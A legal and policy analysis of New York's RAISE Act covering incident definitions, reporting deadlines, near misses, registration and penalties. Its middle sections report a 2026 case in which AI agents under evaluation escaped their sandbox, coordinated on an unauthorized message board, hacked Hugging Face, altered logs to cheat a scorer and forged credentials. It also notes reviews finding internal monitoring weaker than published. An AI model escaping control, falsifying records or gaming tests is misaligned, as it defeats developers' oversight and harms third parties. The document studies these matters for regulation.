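- evading the control of its developer or user

Because the damage must come from one incident, widespread small harms may not qualify. If a model carried out a thousand frauds that each cost the victim $2 million, the $2 billion total would count only if a court treated the frauds as a single incident. Property can be intangible, so the destruction of valuable data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

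The act also excludes some risks. Information from a model does not count if it is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a textbook chapter on pathogens therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the act, but one that corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes might. Advice that is otherwise available only from another company's chatbot is not excluded, since that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. The other exclusions are for lawful activity by the federal government and for harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

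### The four kinds of incident

A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, theft or alteration of the weights, or loss of control of the model if the incident causes death or bodily injury to even one person. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which most naturally means harm above the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold.

Deception is the only item on the list that requires no harm. It covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, so a developer does not have to report deception that occurs in such a test. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." The act does not define deceptive techniques or loss of control.

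### The deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

Without the reasonable-belief test, a company could postpone the deadline by waiting to decide whether an incident had occurred. Suppose an engineer finds clear evidence of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday and the legal department confirms it on Friday. Under the test, the report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The test would have no effect if the company could count from Friday instead, as it might argue the word "or" allows.

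The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memo, which mentioned only a determination. The final text is more useful to the ASSET Unit because internal messages could show that staff knew enough to require a report days before their managers reached a conclusion.

The report can be short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A company that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. DIGIT could ask for more by regulation, since the act mentions information after an incident among the further requirements DIGIT may consider.

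If a developer finds that a critical safety incident is putting people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. It probably must still report the incident to DIGIT, since the two reports serve different purposes, but the act could be clearer about this.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and most kinds of incident qualify only if someone has been hurt. If a model had escaped its developer's control and was about to cause a first injury, the company might therefore have no duty under the act to warn anyone, unless the model had also deceived it. Other laws might still require a warning.

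### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these definitions. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company meant to keep the models off the internet, but they got around its controls, communicated through unauthorized channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

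Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that roughly 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored so that the agents could cheat on it. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack, and the released model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

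Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It notified Hugging Face and announced its involvement on July 21.

### Whether the act would have required a report

The RAISE Act was not in force in July, so no court or agency has had to decide how it would apply. Based on the Act's text alone, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the break-in.

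The four definitions matter only if the models were frontier models. OpenAI says only that the internal model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside regulation. If he is right, the act would not have applied. If both models were above the threshold, whether the incident had to be reported depends on the definitions.

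**Access to model weights.** Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. It therefore does not meet this definition, which requires an injury. Even if the agents had copied the full weights of OpenAI's most capable model, the theft would not have been reportable under this definition until it led to an injury.

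**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk quite well, because they carried out a cyberattack that no human directed and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far less than $1 billion.

**Loss of control.** The act requires death or bodily injury, so the incident does not meet this definition either, even though hundreds of agents leaving their test environment to attack another company is close to what most people would mean by losing control of a model.

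**Deception of the developer** is the only definition with a real chance of covering the break-in. Arnold and Llerena consider its first two elements arguable and the required increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy.

The first issue is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents altered parts of their own activity records, but that in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could say that cheating on a test is different from deceiving the company. That argument is fairly weak because the agents believed they were misleading a system that checked their work for OpenAI. A person who lies on a bank's online application has deceived the bank, even if only software reads the form. OpenAI's timeline also records that agents forged administrator credentials for one of its internal services.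 Clearly, access permissions are a control and a forged credential is deceptive.

Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. The public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that the evaluation was meant to elicit hacking ability on a specific task, not an attack on a real company. They also note that California, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically.

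Their reading fits the law's wording better. The exception covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior," meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. But in its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its evaluation was meant to measure the models' cyber capabilities. Some of the earlier conduct also happened outside any evaluation. OpenAI says its agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during training runs in May and June.

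The last requirement is that the deception demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could quote OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The definition does not require a catastrophe to happen, so the small amount of damage is not decisive.

OpenAI could point out that the safeguards were deliberately weak, that the main model was never intended for release, and that the company deactivated it afterward. A bigger problem for the state is that the deception itself must demonstrate the added risk. The break-in revealed a great deal about the agents' ability to attack computer systems, but false records meant to win a better test score are weaker evidence of a risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The forged credentials are better evidence, since they helped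 the agents get past OpenAI's security. The act also does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A court could rule for either side, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise that no report was due.

California officials reached the same conclusion under their state's law. In August 2026, a deputy director of the state's emergency services office told legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. California still sued OpenAI over the break-in that November. The officials' view does not bind New York, but it makes it harder to argue that a company should have known it had to report, because the two states' definitions are the same.

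### Whether the models had a link to New York

The state would also have to connect the models to New York. This is easy for GPT-5.6 Sol if customers there could use it. The test concerns the model, so it should not matter that the copies in the attack were running in a laboratory elsewhere.

The internal research model, which was mainly responsible, is a harder case. OpenAI had not deployed it, so the state would need other evidence of a link to New York, such as training work by staff in an office there. If the only link was that the agents reached a computer in New York, the state could argue that the model was operating wherever its agents acted. OpenAI would answer that a model operates where its servers are, even when its agents reach computers elsewhere.

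DIGIT will have a starting point for such questions because a company's disclosure statement must list all its offices in the state, though it doesn't have to specify which models the staff there work on.

### When the clock would have started

If the deception definition did apply, and OpenAI first had enough facts on July 20, when it connected its agents to the attack, its report would have been due on July 23. The public announcement on July 21 came before that deadline, but a blog post does not count as a report to DIGIT.

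The state might argue for an earlier date. OpenAI says an internal team saw message board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May. The company opened a security incident on July 5, but the leaders handling it did not know how significant the agents' communication was. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their company, so poor communication between teams would not necessarily excuse a late report.

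Even so, the observations in May probably did not support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident had occurred. They showed agents breaking the rules of their training environment, which falls short of materially increased catastrophic risk. The facts available by July 19, when agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, provide stronger support for that belief. The 24-hour rule would not have applied on any of these dates, because nobody's life was in danger.

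### Near misses

The final act excludes most near misses, which are events that could have led to serious harm but did not. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered many more. According to the National Law Review, that bill's definition of "safety incident" included four types of event short of actual harm, if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The table compares the two versions for events in which nobody is hurt. Each "yes" in the June 2025 column applies only when there is such evidence.

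| Event | June 2025 bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Yes | No |
| An outsider uses a frontier model without authorization | Yes | No |
| A model breaks through its controls without deceiving its developer | Yes | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in everyday work | Probably | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

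The June bill would have been much more likely to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The agents acted on their own in ways no user had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased, but the meaning of deception would not have mattered.

Mission Local reports that after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations. It also reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. California's law did not cover those cases either. KQED points out that officials cannot tell how often similar incidents have happened at companies that did not disclose them.

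Arnold and Llerena argue that this defeats the purpose of reporting. A disaster that kills dozens of people will be on the news whether or not the developer files a form, so officials learn the most from reports of events that stopped short of disaster. They also object that a company may have to investigate before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or had become more dangerous, when reports are supposed to prompt that kind of investigation.

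The argument is persuasive, but a broad rule would have drawbacks. The same article cites METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable within 72 hours, DIGIT would receive many trivial reports, and engineers might spend the first days of a real emergency on paperwork. A spokesperson for California's emergency services office told Mission Local that the state's law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Arnold and Llerena suggest allowing more time for less urgent events and letting companies combine some reports anonymously, which would solve much of the problem.

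Since the break-in, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. An expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could have both safety and competitive motives, but neither determines whether near-miss reporting is a good idea.

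The proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require companies to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, according to StateScoop. Senator Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced the bill in late October 2026. Companies would have to report even without injury or deception, but lawmakers would need to explain what makes an increase significant to avoid the arguments that the present wording allows.

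DIGIT may be able to act before then by using its power over additional reporting to create a separate near-miss report with a longer deadline, leaving the definition of a critical safety incident unchanged. A company might object that the legislature considered a broader definition and replaced it, so an agency should not bring it back by regulation. DIGIT would answer that the act allows further requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency," and that near-miss reports clearly do that. The rule would be easier to defend if it covered a few specific events, such as the theft of model weights or an agent's unauthorized entry into another company's systems.

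Until DIGIT or the legislature acts, the state may learn of some near misses through internal-use summaries. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from the July break-in, it would have had to include that assessment in its next summary to DIGIT, possibly months later. A large developer could also promise in its frontier AI framework to report near misses, and it would then have to keep that promise.

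### Reports under a federal standard

The act lets DIGIT accept incident reports that a company makes under federal rules. The law firm Cooley calls this federal reciprocity in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). DIGIT must first adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That document must set a standard substantially equivalent to New York's reporting rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require any report to New York.

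A developer can choose to use the federal standard by notifying DIGIT. Meeting that standard then counts as meeting New York's, and the developer sends DIGIT a copy of each critical safety incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. Failing to meet the federal standard violates the RAISE Act. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that chose to rely on it, because the ASSET Unit could sue a large developer for missing a deadline that no federal agency could enforce.

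Companies would save little work if they still had to send New York every report, but they would have only one set of definitions and deadlines to follow. The arrangement covers only incident reports, so frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries would still be due under New York's rules. DIGIT must withdraw its approval if the federal standard stops being equivalent, for example because Congress extends the deadline from three days to a month.

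DIGIT has no obvious federal standard to name yet, since the United States has no comprehensive AI law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill that also covers some near misses, would be one candidate if Congress passed it. Companies that chose to comply through such a standard might send New York reports that its own law does not require.

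## How the state would learn of a violation

Most evidence of a violation will initially be inside an AI company, and the Attorney General can sue only over violations her office knows about. DIGIT will often be the first to know, because companies file their registrations, incident reports and internal-use summaries with it. The ASSET Unit will have to find the rest through published documents, complaints, tips from workers and its own investigations.

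### Registration with DIGIT

From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the costs of administering the act. The filing portal opened on November 10, a little over seven weeks before the requirement took effect. Unlike a licensing agency, DIGIT has no grounds under the act for turning away a company that files a complete statement and pays.

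The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists what the statement must contain. A company must give every name it does business under, its main address, its offices in New York and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so one with many shareholders will often have nobody to list.

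A statement lasts two years, but a company must renew it sooner if ownership of the model changes or if anything it reported changes materially. AI laboratories that often raise money could have to refile often, since a new investor with a 5% stake would probably count as a material change.

Little of this helps anyone judge whether a company manages its risks well. The contacts may be the most useful part for the ASSET Unit, because their job includes receiving inquiries from government bodies other than DIGIT. But the act sets no deadline for answering, and a brief, unhelpful reply would not clearly break any rule.

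The fees are meant to cover the full cost of administering the act. The Department of Financial Services divides that cost among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares," but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the work cost $5 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the bill on the biggest companies. DIGIT will have to choose a formula, and a company that dislikes it may challenge it.

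A company that fails to register, or that files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in the large category. This is too low to deter a company that wants to stay off the register. Two other consequences probably matter more. The Attorney General could argue that the missing statement is grounds for a lawsuit, and DIGIT's public list of registrants will let competitors and journalists see who is absent.

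DIGIT's harder problem is identifying a company that should have registered but didn't. Revenue is often public, but training compute usually is not, and an unregistered company has not given the state a contact to ask.

### DIGIT's other powers

DIGIT can add reporting requirements, and it could use that power to ask for evidence that a company is following its framework, such as a yearly statement of which promised tests the company ran and when. This would be more useful to an investigator than another description of the company's plans. The act does not authorize DIGIT to inspect a company's offices or test its models, so DIGIT would still rely on what the company chose to write.

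DIGIT's annual report, due from January 2028, must also include anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two legislative committees. The Attorney General is not a required recipient, though DIGIT is free to send her a copy. With perhaps five or ten companies registered, DIGIT may struggle to describe an incident in any detail without revealing which company it involved.

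### DIGIT's staff and the Binghamton center

On September 21, 2026, seven weeks before the portal opened, Hochul announced the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman. According to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Gilman is a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. His background suits building a filing system and checking whether companies use it properly, but DIGIT will also need people who can tell from a risk assessment when a company ran the wrong test.

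His department has useful experience. The law firm Jones Walker says it has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, and some of the same skills apply to protecting model weights. But Alston & Bird, another law firm, points out that the department's authority over AI developers outside finance is new, and bank examiners have had no reason to learn how a laboratory tests a model for signs of deception.

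Some technical help could come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Hochul announced the center in January. Tom Secunda, who co-founded Bloomberg, and other donors gave $30 million toward it (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). The center plans to test frontier systems and train AI safety experts.

If the center's researchers tested a released model and got results that contradicted the developer's transparency report, the ASSET Unit would have a reason to investigate. To test an unreleased model, they would need the company's permission, because the RAISE Act gives the center no right of access. In a few years, the center's graduates could also help with enforcement by filling jobs at both state offices.

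### From DIGIT to the Attorney General

Under the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, but it does not have to. It "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate," so it could consider forwarding a report and decide against it without breaking the law. It may take into account any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it has no deadline for deciding.

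The relationship between the two offices therefore matters more than the wording. The simplest solution would be a written agreement that DIGIT will forward every incident report within a day or two and tell the unit about any missing summary. The act's forwarding rule covers only documents that DIGIT has received, so DIGIT would have nothing to forward if a company never sent a summary, even though a missing filing is one of the easiest violations to prove.

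DIGIT has some reasons to be selective about which reports it shares with the Attorney General. Companies may write more candidly to an office that mostly collects information than to one that sues them, and internal-use summaries could contain details that would help an attacker. Still, companies cannot count on DIGIT keeping their reports from the Attorney General, since the act directs it to consider sharing them. Routinely withholding reports would weaken the state's enforcement a good deal and make companies only slightly more candid.

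The reports will mostly stay out of public view. The exemption from New York's public records law covers incident reports as well as internal-use summaries, and it continues to apply after DIGIT sends them to another agency. A journalist who suspects that DIGIT ignored a serious report could not use that law to obtain it.

### Public complaints and subpoenas

DIGIT must also set up a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review the reports that developers submit, but it only "may" review those from the public. This discretion is understandable, because a public form will attract many complaints about minor problems with chatbots, but it also means that a well-founded report from an outsider could go unread.

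The form includes a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which an outsider may be unable to answer. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it did not yet know whose agents were responsible, let alone whether they had deceived their developer. Someone who notices a different kind of violation, such as a company changing its framework without explanation, would do better to complain directly to the Attorney General.

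Once the unit has a lead, it can demand documents. The RAISE Act has no subpoena provision, but it leaves remedies under other laws intact. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General issue subpoenas when she investigates repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. The statute defines "repeated" to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single late report might qualify. If the office files a lawsuit, it can also obtain documents and testimony through pretrial discovery.

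Subpoenas could cover test results, internal messages, security logs and the unredacted versions of published documents. A company can ask a judge to cancel a subpoena, and New York courts expect the office to show that its inquiry has some factual basis and that the material is relevant. So the unit can't routinely demand every laboratory's records to check for violations. For conduct inside a company, that factual basis will often have to come from someone who works there.

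### Workers who report

The Attorney General's office issued an alert in September 2026 promoting its whistleblower portal to AI workers. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, workers can file complaints confidentially and without giving their names. The alert invited reports from anyone with relevant inside knowledge and was not about any particular company.

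Anonymity gives a worker only limited protection. If only six people saw a test result, the company can guess who reported it as soon as the state subpoenas the result. Investigators may also find it harder to ask follow-up questions of someone they cannot identify. A worker with a serious complaint will therefore want to know whether the law prohibits the company from firing them.

The RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, contains no section on employees. Jones Walker said the earlier version barred retaliation against employees who told their company or the Attorney General about substantial risks of critical harm. The amended act preserves rights under other laws, so workers must rely on New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law.

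Section 740 gives workers fairly strong protection. It forbids an employer to retaliate against a worker for reporting to a supervisor or a public body something the worker reasonably believes breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can seek reinstatement, lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously or willfully, punitive damages.

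The RAISE Act doesn't mention this protection but makes it more useful. Before January 1, an engineer who reported that her company had skipped a promised safety test might have had to show a reasonable belief that the public was in danger, which is difficult for a risk that may never materialize. After that date, a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law, so the engineer needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to follow it.

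A worker who goes straight to the anonymous portal could lose protection, perhaps without realizing it, unless an exception applies. Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, so that the employer has a chance to fix the problem. The statute's exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence.

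The other gap is geographical, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California. An engineer in San Francisco who writes to James's office would probably have to rely on California's laws against retaliation. California's frontier AI law has a whistleblower section for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. New York's legislature could add a similar section to the RAISE Act, preferably one that also protects workers who report directly to DIGIT or the Attorney General.

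### Checking a company against its framework

How much an outsider can discover depends heavily on the type of violation.

| Violation | Who could notice | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No published framework | Anyone | Knowing that the company meets the compute and revenue tests |
| Unexplained change to a framework | Anyone who kept the old version | The company may replace the old version without notice |
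| No transparency report for a new model | Anyone | Secret training totals |
| No internal-use summary | DIGIT | The company may say it made no assessment |
| Unreported critical safety incident | Employees, sometimes a victim | A victim may not know which model was involved |
| Broken promise about internal safeguards | Employees, reviewers with inside access | Confidential records |

Internal safeguards are the hardest to check, and even a company that publishes a lot may leave out the evidence that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in redacted form in August 2026, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. It covers automated checks that run after the fact, measures that block dangerous actions, and the limitations of both. Few companies have published as much detail on this.

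Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, then read the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

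This is a serious problem with relying on publication alone to expose violations. Even with an expert's help, an ASSET Unit lawyer who read the public report carefully would have formed too favorable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But an investigator might need those examples to decide whether a company has kept a promise to monitor its models effectively.

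Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. It was not an audit, since they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and so were largely checking the company's reasoning against its own account of the facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A company with more to hide could use the same terms to suppress a critical review, or decline to be reviewed.

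Even with better access, outside reviewers cannot always reach a firm conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

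A similar dispute could arise over a threshold in a framework that the RAISE Act makes binding. If a company had promised extra precautions above the threshold and had not taken them, the state's case would depend on whether the company's models had crossed it. To win, the ASSET Unit would have to show that they probably had. A finding that they "plausibly" had would not be enough, even from specialists whom the company had given unusual access.

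Independent audits would help because an auditor could look at the records routinely, without waiting for a tip. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop. New York's act only requires a large developer to explain how it uses outside parties, and lets the developer choose them and negotiate the terms.

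### Whether the unit can use what it learns

The ASSET Unit's big advantage over METR is that it can compel a company to produce evidence and the company cannot veto its conclusions, but METR already employs people who know what to ask for. A subpoena for "all documents concerning safety" might bring in two million pages and a long argument in court. Someone who understands monitoring systems would instead ask for the alerts from a particular week, the rule that was supposed to trigger them, and the messages of the engineers who reviewed them.

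Five registered companies would send DIGIT about twenty internal-use summaries a year, plus incident reports, and would publish five frameworks and perhaps a few dozen transparency reports. Two or three competent people could read all of this routine paperwork, but a contested investigation of one laboratory's internal safeguards could occupy them for months.

Money may also be a constraint. DIGIT can recover its costs from the companies it oversees, but the fee provision does not clearly extend to the Attorney General's investigations. The unit will probably have to compete for funds within an office that does many other things. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James 2026), the Attorney General announced the unit alongside a forced labor lawsuit against the operators of a former hotel in Rochester, the arrest of a real estate broker and a lifetime ban on a Syracuse landlord. The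 unit's engineers may also be busy with another division's scam case when an incident report arrives.

The unit has no published budget or headcount and was still hiring in November, so it is unlikely to be able to take on a technical dispute with a major laboratory in early 2027. It could begin with missing registrations, absent frameworks and late reports, which lawyers can prove mostly from dates and documents. For anything harder, hiring outside experts for a single case would be quicker than building a permanent team, provided they are not also working for the company under investigation. That condition rules out more people than it would in most industries, because many leading evaluators depend on the laboratories for access.

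## What the Attorney General can sue for

Section 1427 of the RAISE Act lets the Attorney General ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It does not provide for court orders requiring a company to change its conduct. To get those, the ASSET Unit would have to use an older and broader law, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law. The state's highest court is now considering how broadly that law applies.

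### The four grounds

Under the New York State Senate's text, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, or produces one that does not comply with the act
- makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids
- fails to report an incident as the act requires
- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework

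The state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to break the law. A company that reports an incident two days late because the employee in charge was on vacation has still committed a violation. However, good faith can excuse a statement that was reasonable at the time.

One problem could produce a violation on every ground. Suppose a company's framework promises constant monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, and its engineers switch the monitor off for a month to save computing power. During that month an agent deceives the company in a way that qualifies as a critical safety incident, and nobody reports it. The company assesses the resulting risk but leaves the assessment out of its next internal-use summary. An executive then tells a conference that the monitor ran all year. A court could order at most $10 million for these four violations ($1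 million plus three times $3 million).

The judge sets the amount according to the severity of the violation, but the act does not define severity. The company in the example would argue that the lapse was minor because no disaster followed. The state could answer that switching off a safeguard on a very capable model is serious even if the company was lucky. The state's argument fits the act better, since most of these duties exist to prevent disasters.

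The act also preserves a company's right to argue that someone else was responsible for any harm. This argument might persuade a judge to set a lower penalty, but it would not defeat a claim that a report was late.

The list does not clearly cover the duty to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years. A company that destroyed the text might therefore owe no penalty under the act, even though the destruction could make an improper redaction much harder to prove.

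### Counting violations

The act does not specify how to count violations. If a company publishes its framework thirty days late, the state might claim one violation or thirty. The company has the better argument that there was only one. DIGIT's penalty for failing to register runs by the day, which suggests that legislators would have written a daily penalty for the Attorney General if they had wanted one. The state could more easily claim separate violations if a company broke the same promise for five models.

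A company might also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has found the company liable. On that reading, all four violations in the example would be first violations, and the maximum would fall from $10 million to $4 million. The state would reply that "subsequent" means later. That is the more natural meaning, but judges sometimes read unclear penalty clauses in the defendant's favor.

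### What the penalties amount to

The version passed in June 2025, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had caps ten times as high. California's law caps penalties at a flat $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The table compares the maximum penalty for four violations with the $500 million revenue floor for large frontier developers and with $50 billion, a round figure for a leading laboratory's annual revenue.

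| | First violation | Each later violation | Four violations | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, final text | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million | 2% | 0.02% |
| June 2025 bill | $10 million | $30 million | $100 million | 20% | 0.2% |
| California | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | 0.8% | 0.008% |

A laboratory with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in less than two hours. For penalties to reach 1% of that revenue, the state would have to prove 168 violations and win the maximum for each. But $10 million in penalties could hurt a company just above the revenue floor, especially one that is losing money.

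The final text is tougher than the June bill in one respect. The June bill banned false statements only if a company made them knowingly, in or about its required documents. The ASSET Unit can sue over a misleading statement made anywhere, and it won't have to prove what executives knew.

### Using section 63(12) to fill the gaps

Section 1427 does not penalize smaller developers, and it gives the state no way to make a company publish a missing document. The June bill would have allowed injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, but the final text allows only monetary penalties.

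Under Section 63(12), the Attorney General can ask a trial court, on five days' notice, to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality and order restitution and damages, according to Justia's *2025 New York Laws* (2025). The law, which dates from 1956, applies to businesses of any size and also lets the office issue subpoenas. Allen and Vacco (2024) note in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact* that James has used it against nursing homes, debt relief companies and businesses that have little contact with consumers.

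Section 63(12) is useful here because it covers "illegality", and breaking the RAISE Act is illegal whether or not it deceives anyone. James's office has taken a broad view of what counts as illegality. In a 2021 case, it subpoenaed documents to decide whether to sue under section 63(12), state traffic statutes and a Poughkeepsie local law, according to the New York State Unified Court System. If breaches of traffic law can support such a case, breaches of an AI safety law presumably can too.

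A small developer that failed to report two incidents would fit section 63(12) easily. If it failed to report only one, the state could argue that the illegality is persistent, since the statute defines "persistent" to include continuing an illegal act and the report is still missing. A judge could order the company to file the report and hold the company in contempt if it refused. Restitution would usually be small, because a missing report rarely costs an identifiable person money.

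The state could ask for both a RAISE Act penalty and an order under section 63(12) against a large developer. A judge might order the company to resume a promised test, or to stop offering a model in New York until it published the transparency report. An order banning a model because it is too dangerous would be much harder to get, since the final act does not prohibit releasing an unsafe model.

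Companies have two decent arguments against using section 63(12) this way. The first is that the RAISE Act lacks a clause found in another article of New York's business law, which expressly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12) and allows injunctions. The second is that the June bill included a power to seek injunctions and lawmakers left it out of the rewrite, which a company could present as a deliberate choice.

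The state has the stronger argument, because the RAISE Act provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law," and section 63(12) had been law for about seventy years. The missing injunction clause may also reflect the California law on which the rewrite was modeled more than any decision to weaken the Attorney General's other powers.

### What the courts have decided

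The main recent decision comes from *People v Trump*, the civil fraud case that James brought in 2022 against Donald Trump, his company and several executives. She accused them of inflating his wealth in financial statements to banks and insurers. A five-judge appeals court issued three opinions, one of them by Moulton (2025). Four judges agreed that section 63(12) gave James the power to sue, and the fifth would have dismissed the case. No opinion won a majority, so the decision is a less secure precedent than the four votes suggest.

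The court upheld orders that included an independent monitor and an independent director of compliance. It threw out an award of about $464 million, which Moulton and one colleague considered an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

In an AI case, orders like the ones that survived would be more useful than money. A court-appointed monitor inside a laboratory could check whether the company was running the tests it promised, which DIGIT has no clear power to do. Judging by the lost award, the ASSET Unit probably can't get around the RAISE Act's caps by demanding, for example, all the revenue from a model that a company released without a transparency report.

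The unit could also sue a company for fraud under section 63(12), with or without a RAISE Act violation. The New York Appellate Digest (2016) describes an earlier ruling by the same appeals court that section 63(12) supports a standalone fraud claim, with a six-year time limit. Such a claim would be useful for models below the RAISE Act's computing threshold, because it does not depend on how a company trained its model.

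However, all five judges in the Trump case thought the state must show that a false statement was material. The statement must have been important enough that a reasonable person would give it real weight, even if it changed no one's decision. A false claim about protection against cyberattacks would probably be material to a bank buying an AI system. It is less clear that a false claim about biological weapons tests would matter to someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals.

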